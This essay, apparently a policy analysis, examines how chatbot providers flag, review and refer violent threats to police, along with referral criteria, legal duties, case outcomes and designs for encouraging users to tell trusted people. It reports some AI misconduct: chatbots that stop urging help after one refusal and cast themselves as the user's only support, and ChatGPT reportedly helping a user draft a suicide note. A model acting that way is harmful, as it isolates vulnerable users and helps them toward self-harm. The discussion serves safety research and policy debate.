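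## The provider as recipient: detection, review and referral to police

Redirection works only if Daniel agrees to tell someone, but the chatbot's provider also receives his words and can make a proactive referral to the police without his consent. For this to protect his old manager, software has to flag the conversation, a reviewer has to take it seriously, and the company has to decide to report it. The police then have to find Daniel and intervene effectively.

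### From automated flag to police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using tools that include classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), blocklists and software that recognises known files.

Trained staff then read the flagged message in context and look at the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. Investigators rate the overall risk using structured criteria that OpenAI has not published. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

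Most cases in which OpenAI takes action, including most bans for violence, stay between the company and the user. A ban would cut Daniel off from the chatbot he confides in, but it wouldn't alert the manager or anyone else to the danger.

After the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025, OpenAI created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff to users who seem to be becoming more dangerous, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article republished by The Star. The people who check such alerts cannot work around the clock as scanning software can. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

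Reviewers can also see a danger and misjudge it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI deactivated a stalker's account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons. A human team reviewed the account the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was targeting, but OpenAI allegedly warned none of them.

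### What OpenAI changed in its criteria

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account without referring the case to them.

Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had made its criteria for referring accounts to police more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). The new criteria allow for cases in which a user doesn't mention the target, means and timing of an attack but OpenAI still sees a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

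O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of that work probably took place before the attack. She did not mention anyone rechecking accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rules. Such a check might have led staff to Van Rootselaar while she was still alive.

The new criteria still require violence to be imminent. Suppose Daniel types in October that his manager will not live to see Christmas. A reviewer no longer needs him to name a weapon or a date, but may decide that the violence is not close enough to report because Christmas is two months away. Like many bystanders, a provider is therefore least likely to report early remarks, which leave the most time to act.

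OpenAI's 2025 policy also ruled out referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. That is understandable when users endanger only themselves, but many attackers are also suicidal. A reviewer who treated Logan Moyer's question about killing, repentance and suicide as a self-harm case would have had no reason to call the police.

O'Leary also made four voluntary commitments: direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, regular checks on the thresholds for automated flags, and openness about reporting.

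### What six companies disclose

Users can learn the rules for referral only from what companies publish. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected in October 2026. The researchers drew up eight criteria for a justified referral, based partly on American rules about when doctors, therapists and communications companies may break confidentiality.

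They called some criteria required and others recommended. A company must meet a "presumptive" criterion except in narrow circumstances it has announced in advance.

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
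| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company required one |
| Human judgement based on facts in the conversation, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI described a human decision, and no company published the deciding factors |
| Suitable recipient, with only risks to others going to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI limited police referrals in this way |
| Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft named the types of information and limited the amount |
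| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because this is a task for the state |
| Notice before and after | Required before, recommended after | Only OpenAI published both a procedure and criteria, and no company promised to tell users afterwards |

Three of the researchers separately judged each company on every criterion except control over punishment, counting notice before and notice after as two items. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, and they settled the other seven by majority. They acknowledge that this agreement shows how consistently they applied their guidelines, not whether the guidelines are right.

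OpenAI's good results depend on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety notice limits referrals to planned violence, but its later privacy policy lets it share information with governments to protect rights and property, among other purposes. The researchers gave priority to the notice because it deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy takes priority instead, none of the six companies limits referrals to serious physical harm. None of them has said which kind of document takes priority.

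The study covers only what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A company with a vague policy might rarely call the police, and one with a narrow policy might apply it loosely.

### Permission to disclose and duties to protect

US law generally stops technology companies from handing over users' private messages without a court's permission. Under an emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, a provider may give the government relevant messages if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act does not require providers to do this, but companies that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it.

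Congress wrote the Act in the early days of email, and the study of company policies does not settle whether the Act applies directly to chatbots. If it does, its wording helps explain why companies emphasise imminence. A provider would have to believe the matter could not wait before reporting Daniel's October remark.

Therapists have a stronger obligation in some places. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained him, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

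In April 2026 the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed a similar duty for AI companies, applied narrowly and case by case. People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, which makes the analogy attractive, but a therapist knows the patient and can ask who the manager is, how serious the remark was and whether Daniel has a gun. A reviewer at a provider may have only a few typed lines about someone Daniel calls "my old boss".

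Such a duty could also shift companies' mistakes from missed threats to needless reports. A provider that risks a large damages award for missing an attack, but pays nothing for a needless police visit, has good reason to report doubtful cases. Lior's proposal to keep the duty narrow might weaken this incentive but could not remove it.

### What has happened after referrals

OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they concerned or how the total compared with earlier quarters. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) also stresses that the number is OpenAI's own and comes with no breakdown.

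The Star reports about 800 million weekly users, so 200 referrals is one for every four million users. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. Part of the difference is that the law requires those reports and software can recognise copies of known images, but it can't identify someone planning a killing by matching their messages to a list of known sentences.

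OpenAI claims its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not promised to include referral counts by country or the share of reports that proved mistaken. For now, the evidence on outcomes comes mainly from cases like these four.

| User | What the user allegedly wrote | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
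| Woman in Florida, September 2026 | Told Claude she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office and had a new gun | Arrest and a felony charge |
| Man reported to San Francisco police, August 2026 | Told Claude he had a rifle and Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | No detention or charge; he said he was joking |
| Man in Florida, March 2026 | Told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
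| Farmer in Brazil, 2026 | Discussed with ChatGPT killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police | 54 days in custody, then release with an electronic tag; he denies guilt |

*Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first case. The 30-year-old woman allegedly sent the first threat early on 26 September and mentioned the gun the next night. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers alerted the authorities, and deputies arrested her at home before the end of the month. She faces up to 15 years in prison. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the arrest. But the account rests on the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

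Anthropic and the police moved quickly, but we don't know whether they prevented an attack. The charge is based on what the suspect wrote, and according to the sheriff, she told officers she used Claude like a diary. Some laws against threats apply only when another person receives the threat or could see it. Whether a message typed only to a chatbot meets that requirement is a separate legal question.

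*The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post, includes the San Francisco case. Al Jazeera dates Anthropic's report to August, while Common Dreams places it "last year". Common Dreams also says Anthropic told police the man was going to kill everyone at the company but gave them no transcripts, so they could not judge his tone. Anthropic was reporting a threat to its own staff, and might have been slower to report a threat to a stranger's manager.

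At least three Claude conversations had reached police since August, according to the headline of a Tom's Hardware article linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). This figure is a minimum based on known cases.

The ex-girlfriend case is the best evidence that a referral may have saved someone. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who had noted his ex-girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre and shoot her if she rejected him. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to police in Florida. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), concludes that the referral plausibly prevented harm.

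He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. He also told ChatGPT that he had sent his ex-girlfriend photographs of guns. If he did send them, she already had a warning she could take to the police, and OpenAI's report added to it.

The Brazilian case shows that a referral may have to pass through agencies in more than one country. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to a Kyrgyz news site's summary of BBC reporting that Rijo cites. OpenAI linked to that summary to support its third-quarter claims. But the farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was arrested around 20 June, before the quarter began.

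The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A threat assessor would want both, because a man who agrees with a chatbot's suggestion may be less committed than one who thought of the plan himself. Sending both conflicts with the study's requirement that companies pass on as little information as possible. A compromise would be to send the relevant exchanges in full and leave out the rest of the account.

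### How many harmless users a good detector flags

Because so few users are planning an attack, even an accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, and one in a million, or 800 people, reveals a real plan for targeted violence during a year. The detector flags 90 per cent of them, or 720. The table shows the results at different false-alarm rates.

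| Share of harmless users flagged in a year | Harmless users flagged | Real planners flagged | Harmless users per real planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000,000 | 720 | about 11,100 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 720 | about 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 720 | about 110 |

In the middle row, the detector leaves 99.9 per cent of harmless users unflagged, but only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning an attack. If planners are ten times rarer than assumed, the figure falls to about one in 11,000.

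These error rates cover a whole year. A detector that wrongly flagged a different 0.1 per cent of harmless users each week would flag about 5 per cent of them, or 40 million people, by the end of the year.

Human review is meant to solve this problem. In the middle row, reviewers would have to read about 800,000 accounts, which at ten minutes each would take about 67 full-time staff a year. If they refer 80 per cent of the real planners they see and 1 per cent of the harmless users, the police will receive reports on 576 planners and 8,000 harmless people, or about 14 harmless people for each planner.

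The provider in this example tells the police about 72 per cent of all planners. If the police stop half of those attacks, they stop 36 per cent of all planned attacks. That is close to the 40 per cent needed to make up for lost human listeners in the earlier illustration, but it involves 8,000 needless reports a year.

All these rates are invented, and OpenAI has not made its real ones public. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make a little over 800 referrals a year, about a tenth as many as in the example. We cannot tell from the total alone whether it is lower because OpenAI is much better at dismissing harmless users, because it misses many planners, or because few planners reveal anything.

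Harmless users can look dangerous. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that false alarms come from people writing fiction, people indulging in fantasy, and researchers who invent threats to test the chatbot. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm.

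### How a provider compares with a bystander

A provider has some advantages over Daniel's sister. It has a dated record of his exact words, while she has to rely on memory. She might also miss a remark because she is tired or the television is on, and she may be afraid of losing his friendship. Marple argues that a chat is easier to judge than a web search because it contains much more text.

But Daniel's sister knows far more about his life than a reviewer does. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times that judging a threat requires researching where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to act. A reviewer can do some of that research, but Daniel's sister can look in his wardrobe for a gun.

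A provider might hold back from reporting a user to the police out of concern for its own reputation or for the user. Marple said OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect badly on its product, such as a chatbot helping a user imagine a shooting. He said that when he worked there, his team mainly reported child abuse material to the police. OpenAI says it is worried about the distress a mistaken report could cause.

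Providers also do not see most chats on business accounts or anything typed to a privately run model, so they cannot detect warning signs there. A user's sister might hear a warning remark whichever chatbot he uses, as long as he still talks to her.

### Whether users will stop confiding

Users who expect a chatbot's provider to report them may say less. Most of the evidence concerns government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying in 2013, people viewed fewer privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles and made fewer searches they thought might attract official attention. In a later survey, most respondents said knowing the government was watching would make them more careful about what they searched for. The study of company policies reviews this research but treats it only as an analogy. It also cites evidence that fear of forced intervention can lead people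 to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

The harm from a loss of candour depends on whom, if anyone, people confide in instead. Suppose 1,000 people planning attacks confide in a chatbot, and its provider gets 200 of the attacks (20 per cent) stopped. Suppose publicity about arrests then leads 300 of these people to stop confiding in it.

| What the 300 do instead | Attacks stopped through the provider | Attacks stopped by people | Total |
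|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody, or use a private model | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Tell a friend or relative, who has a 40% chance of stopping the attack | 140 | 120 | 260 |

If the 300 stop confiding in anyone, the provider has to stop 29 per cent of the remaining attacks, instead of 20 per cent, to make up for the loss. If they go back to confiding in people, the public ends up safer than before. Nobody has measured which is more likely. Silence is more plausible for someone who fears the police, because they may also fear that a friend will call the police. A person who mainly wants company might well go back to a friend.

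The people who leave may not be typical either. Someone serious about an attack has more reason to hide it than someone who is venting, so the remaining chats could contain fewer real plans and just as many false alarms. Far more people would lose a place to talk about violent thoughts they will never act on, and talking would have helped some of them.

### Objections and proposed rules

Civil-liberties critics object both to the reading of private conversations and to what the state does with them. Jenin Younes, a civil-liberties lawyer, accepted that chatbots may help people carry out mass killings, but told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far". Other critics call the Anthropic reports "pre-crime", after the Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed.

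The objection is strongest when a referral meant to prevent an attack leads to prosecution for the conversation itself, as it did for the woman in Florida. The study of company policies proposes that a judge review any use of a referred conversation to punish the user for what they wrote. Police could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. This would protect someone who was only venting, while still letting officers check whether that person had a gun.

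Marple wants the police to decide which threats are credible, and thinks lawmakers should require providers to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do for transactions that may involve crime. Zadig disagrees. The US Constitution limits searches by the government, not by private companies, and he argues that if the law made companies search on the government's behalf, their investigations could become unconstitutional. Mike German, a former FBI agent, says more reports might also overwhelm the police. In the base-rate example, passing on every flag without human review would send them 800,000 reports a year.

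On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors asked for more intervention in letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes their demands:

- Chatbots should refuse information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun.
- When a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should enter a crisis mode that the user cannot undo by calling the conversation role play.
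- People should review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies should refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.
- Companies should publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

Crisis teams would give reviewers another option for someone like Moyer, who seemed suicidal and possibly dangerous to others.

The prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others. OpenAI said in April that it notifies them of imminent and credible risks, but the company chose that rule and decides when a case meets it. In October, it had described AI companies as having a distinct role alongside police, families, mental health professionals and policymakers, who it said have more authority and context.

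OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and respond more cautiously when recent chats contained warning signs. The company is working on a way for ChatGPT to end conversations in which someone fixates on seriously harming another person. Ending a conversation would stop the chatbot from encouraging the user, but the provider would also stop receiving evidence, and the user might continue elsewhere.

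New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a middle course. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises the plan, which is named after the American numbers for the suicide and crisis line (988) and the emergency services (911). After human review, providers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to police. They could decide how to handle worrying conversations that were not clearly illegal, and could direct some users in crisis to 988. The law would require each provider to publish and follow a policy on violence, and providers would be judged on whether they did so in good faith.

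The plan includes privacy protections and imposes no general duty to monitor conversations. These terms answer part of Younes's objection, but they also allow a provider to comply while looking for very little. Daniel's October remark, which mentioned no date or weapon, would probably fall within the provider's discretion even if someone read it.

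## Whether to train chatbots to encourage users to tell someone

Daniel's October remark may be too vague for a provider to report, but his chatbot could still encourage him to repeat it to his sister. Companies already train chatbots to encourage suicidal users to tell someone. They could improve this training and extend it to users who talk about hurting other people. This would take little work and could return some warnings to people who can act on them, though it is unclear how many users would take the advice.

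### From a suggestion to an alert

A company can choose among several ways of getting a user's words to another person, some much more forceful than others.

| Option | In Daniel's case | Who hears | What Daniel decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The chatbot says it might help to talk to someone he trusts | Nobody, unless he acts on it | Whether to tell anyone, whom, and how much |
| Help with telling | The chatbot asks who he could talk to and helps him write a message | His sister, if he sends it | The same, but with help |
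| Live handover | The chatbot connects him to a counsellor | The counsellor | Whether to accept, and how much to say |
| Alert to a named contact | The provider messages his sister, whom he named months earlier | His sister, though perhaps without the details | Whether to sign up and whom to name, but not whether the alert goes out |

An alert goes further than redirection because the provider itself contacts the other person. Unlike a police referral, the alert goes to someone the user picked. A counsellor may know better than Daniel's sister what to ask him, but his sister can come round that evening and take the gun away.

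### Trusted Contact

OpenAI began rolling out an alert of this kind on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can name someone else.
3. If OpenAI's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
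4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or app. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It includes nothing from the chat itself.

Users can remove their contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can already get similar alerts about acute distress.

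The third step gives users a chance to speak for themselves before anyone else does. A user who knows that his brother may get a worrying message within the hour has a strong reason to ring him first.

Trusted Contact covers only self-harm, so a threat against someone else would not trigger it. It might still have helped in a case like Logan Moyer's if it had existed in December 2025. His question about killing, repentance and suicide could have counted as talk of self-harm, and an alert that week might have reminded his parents of the rifles under the stairs. But they already knew he had been suicidal, and they would not have learned from the alert that he was also thinking about killing someone.

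Extending the feature to violence would be difficult. A contact who hears that a friend may be suicidal knows who is in danger, but hearing only that "violence came up" would not identify the target. If OpenAI named the target, it would be passing on a serious accusation that might be false. The contact could also be the target, since a man may name his wife as his contact and months later threaten to kill her. Anyone set on an attack could remove the contact or never name one, so the feature would mostly reach people who were undecided or wanted somebody to know.

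### ThroughLine's plans for violent extremism

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that connects chatbot users to human help. When a chatbot detects a possible crisis involving self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, ThroughLine matches the user with an available service nearby, drawing on 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) describes ThroughLine's plan to extend its crisis work to violent extremism. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to real-world mental health services. ThroughLine was discussing it with the Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch. In April 2026 the tool was being tested and had no release date. An adviser representing the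 Christchurch Call also hoped to offer it to parents, caregivers and gaming forum moderators.

ThroughLine had not decided whether the tool would alert the authorities about dangerous users. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, said the company would consider the risk of provoking someone into worse behaviour. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, called the idea good and necessary, but said its success might depend on the follow-up and the services it sends people to. Daniel has a grudge against one manager and no ideology, so a tool for extremists might not identify him as someone to help.

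### What companies' own rules ask for

In October 2025, OpenAI added a section headed "Respect real-world ties" to its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section says the assistant must support the user's connections to the wider world and must not form any relationship that weakens the user's ability or wish to have human ones. In one example, a user who feels misunderstood thinks about dropping all their friends. The approved reply sympathises, then asks whether the user has thought about telling the friends about these feelings. OpenAI gave this section its highest level of authority, so businesses that build on its models cannot switch it off.

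In the same edition, the approved reply to a user who types "I want to shoot someone" includes a suggestion that it might be good to "talk to someone you trust or seek professional support". OpenAI classes a bare refusal as a minor fault, so its written rules already called for redirection, but only as a mild suggestion. The approved reply includes no questions about whom the user wants to shoot, whether he has a gun or whether anyone knows. The reply to a suicidal user is fuller, with two crisis lines and a suggestion to talk to a friend, a relative or a counsellor.

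The rules go further for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update told the model to encourage involving parents and other trusted adults when credible risks arise. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists encouraging offline relationships among the four commitments behind the update. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how the model should relate to teenagers.

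OpenAI has also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice when someone treats it as their main source of emotional support, and to encourage contact with real people. OpenAI said that this and related changes cut the number of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for GPT-4o.

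According to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, the company runs a classifier on Claude.ai that looks for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and directs users to support.

OpenAI's scores measure what its chatbots write. A model could follow every rule about real-world ties while none of its users told anyone anything.

### Whether redirection works

The best recent test of redirection concerns suicide. In September 2026 Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

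Every chatbot recommended outside help, almost always in its first reply, and nearly all of these recommendations named a specific resource such as a crisis line. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user declined. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

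One of the scripted refusals was "you're the only one I can actually talk to". A good friend would worry on hearing this and encourage the person to talk to others too. But across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, a strong correlation (−0.80). Newer versions stopped sooner than older ones in all five product lines where the researchers could compare them, and persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines.

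Persistence alone isn't enough. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal, but seldom suggested that the user turn to anyone else. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked about the user's safety once the subject had changed. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2 per cent) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

Nepal and colleagues counted a crisis line and a trusted friend as the same kind of referral, so their results don't show how often chatbots suggested someone who knew the user. The study also had no real users who could have acted on the advice. Nepal and colleagues say that which replies best support help-seeking is still untested.

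Encouraging people to seek help may not lead them to do so. Nepal and colleagues cite research finding that only a minority of people call the crisis lines that search engines show them when they look up suicide, and that programmes encouraging people to seek help have improved their attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. OpenAI says ChatGPT suggested professional help to Jesse Van Rootselaar more than 500 times before she attacked the school at Tumbler Ridge.

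Suggesting that a user confide in a friend or relative can fail too. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, killed herself in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, which she had asked to act as a therapist called Harry. Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) discusses an essay by her mother, Laura Reiley. ChatGPT had advised Rottenberg to get professional help and confide in loved ones, but no human knew she intended to die. It had also helped her write a suicide note.

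Reiley argued that ChatGPT had made it easier for her daughter to hide how ill she was. Stacey Freedenthal, the social worker who runs the site, thought it unfair to blame the chatbot for the secrecy. She had once hidden her own suicidal thoughts from everyone, long before chatbots existed. The case shows only that a user can ignore a chatbot's advice to tell someone. A user who followed that advice and recovered would be much less likely to appear in a newspaper.

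#### What young adults want

People may be more willing to accept practical help than a suggestion alone. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 to design their ideal chatbot for emotionally difficult situations. One scenario was struggling with their mental health and being afraid to tell someone close to them.

Participants wanted the chatbot to help them sort out their thoughts, rehearse the conversation and find words for it. One described telling a chatbot how the other person usually reacted, so that it could suggest wording that would not provoke them and a way to leave the conversation if necessary. Many disliked the idea of copying a chatbot's message word for word and wanted a draft they could change, so that what they sent would still sound like them. Several would share chats with their therapist if they gave consent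 and chose which chats to share.

These findings are useful for designing a reply but are weak evidence of how many users want one, because the scenario assumed that preference. It told participants that they had turned to the chatbot to work out whether and how to speak to someone, "not to be comforted in their place". The researchers also excluded people with severe symptoms, and nobody was planning to hurt anyone.

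### The case for training it

If Daniel tells his sister, the warning reaches someone who knows he has lost his job, has seen him drink and can tell whether he is joking. She can ask him about it the next morning and again a week later. She may also tell their mother or the police. Many bystanders do nothing, but they have no chance to act if the warning stays in a chat.

A chatbot can also start encouraging a user to tell someone long before the provider would contact the police, because it can respond at once to a threat that is too vague or distant for the provider to report.

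Mistakes also do far less harm. If a chatbot asked each of the 800,000 harmless users flagged in the earlier example whether they had someone to talk to, most would lose a few seconds. The question might irritate a novelist, but it would not lead to a police visit.

A chatbot can suggest that a user tell someone even if nobody else reads the conversation. It can do so on a business account, where the provider's staff rarely see conversations, or on a laptop with no connection to the provider. People who run their own models can remove this training, but those who only want privacy may have no reason to.

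Finally, the civil-liberties objection to police referrals is much weaker when the company only encourages users to tell someone what they told the chatbot, because users decide whether to do so and whom to tell.

The effect of redirection depends on how many people it persuades. In the earlier model, 100 people planning attacks confided in a chatbot instead of a person, and another 200 who would otherwise have told nobody also confided in it. Human listeners had a 40 per cent chance of stopping an attack, so displacement let 40 more attacks go ahead. If the chatbot persuades a share *r* of all 300 to tell someone with the same chance of stopping the attack, those listeners stop 300 × *r* × 0.4 attacks. This offsets the 40 additional attacks when *r* is one-third.

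With *d* displaced cases and *n* additions, the break-even share is *d* / (*d* + *n*). The 40 per cent cancels out because redirection replaces one human listener with another. If there are no additions, the chatbot breaks even only if it persuades every displaced user to tell someone.

| Share persuaded, out of 300 | People who tell someone | Attacks those listeners stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 6 |
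| 10% | 30 | 12 |
| 33% | 100 | 40 |

Persuading one in three users to tell someone would be hard, given how few people call a crisis line that a search engine shows them. Redirection alone probably can't undo displacement, but even the 5 per cent in the top row would prevent six attacks, and providers could still report the most dangerous cases.

### Objections to training it

#### A determined planner will ignore it

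This is true of some planners, and no wording will change it. But many planners are undecided, as the threat assessment expert who spoke to Mother Jones pointed out. HealthDay's *Study reveals how many Americans consider using a gun* reports a survey in which 21 per cent of people who had violent thoughts were willing to consider letting another person look after their gun in a crisis. Saying this in a survey is easier than handing over a gun, and having violent thoughts is very different from planning an attack. Still, some people who think about violence seem open to letting someone they know limit what they can do.

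A person planning violence who ignores the chatbot's suggestion to tell someone is no more dangerous than before, provided the chatbot also refuses to help with the attack. The main risk is that the company will treat the suggestion as enough and report fewer cases to the police.

#### Repeated suggestions feel like dismissal

A user who has admitted something frightening may take a suggestion to see a professional as a refusal to keep talking. Taylor told Reuters that people in distress often tell a chatbot things they are too embarrassed to say to a person. If the chatbot then shuts down the conversation, he said, nobody knows what happened and the person may still have no support.

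Sudden changes of tone can hurt people who are attached to a chatbot. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied posts about lost or altered AI companions from five Reddit communities. They cite Replika users who called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized" after the company removed a feature in 2023. They recommend preparing users for such changes and using the chatbot to build skills for human relationships.

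The reply to this objection is that chatbots should redirect better, since giving up after one refusal is another way of abandoning the user. The chatbot can continue the conversation and ask what makes it hard to tell someone. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to be a burden. A hotline number doesn't address that worry, but the chatbot could help the user think about whether his brother would really rather not know.

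#### The nearest person may be the wrong one

Advice to tell a relative could put that relative in danger. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school. Other users live with someone who abuses them and would punish them for speaking. The person a user trusts most may also hold the same ideas. Prosecutors allege that Melody Bryant partly shared Van Rootselaar's ideas and gave her tactical advice.

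This objection is the most serious of the four because the advice itself could cause harm. Before suggesting anyone, a chatbot should therefore find out whom the user is angry with and ask how a possible listener would react. If the user is angry with someone at home, it is safer to suggest a counsellor, a teacher or a relative who lives elsewhere. The chatbot should not suggest someone who has encouraged the user toward violence.

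These approaches can all fail because the chatbot gets only the user's side of the story. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants said that when ChatGPT agreed with him, he felt more confident about confronting the other person. A chatbot that helps an angry user decide what to say must be careful not to convince him that he is right before he confronts someone.

#### Users may move to less careful models

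A 2025 New York University study cited by Reuters found that militants' sympathisers moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms moderated more heavily. Van Rootselaar wrote that she would use another AI tool after a series of cautious replies from ChatGPT. Freedenthal expects far fewer suicidal people to confide in ChatGPT if it starts notifying the police, hotline staff or anyone else.

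These warnings apply mostly to strong measures. A user has good reason to leave a chatbot that might call the police, and much less reason to leave one that listens, asks who else knows and offers to help write a text message. Trusted Contact is in between, since it alerts someone about the user, but only someone the user chose. A company could offer the lighter measures to everyone and the alerts only to those who sign up.

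Some users will switch to another chatbot anyway, but one who told his sister first has already warned someone who will still be in his life.

### A better reply to an angry message

Suppose Daniel has been drinking and tells the chatbot that the manager has given his old job to a friend, and that "by Christmas he'll wish he'd kept his mouth shut". Daniel doesn't ask for anything, and he could mean a lawsuit, a beating or a murder.

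A chatbot giving a formulaic reply would tell Daniel that it was sorry he felt this way, that violence is never the answer, and that he might like to talk to someone he trusts or a mental health professional. It would end with a crisis line number. Each sentence is reasonable, but Daniel didn't say he was suicidal, and the chatbot wouldn't have found out what he meant. He would probably end the conversation and keep drinking.

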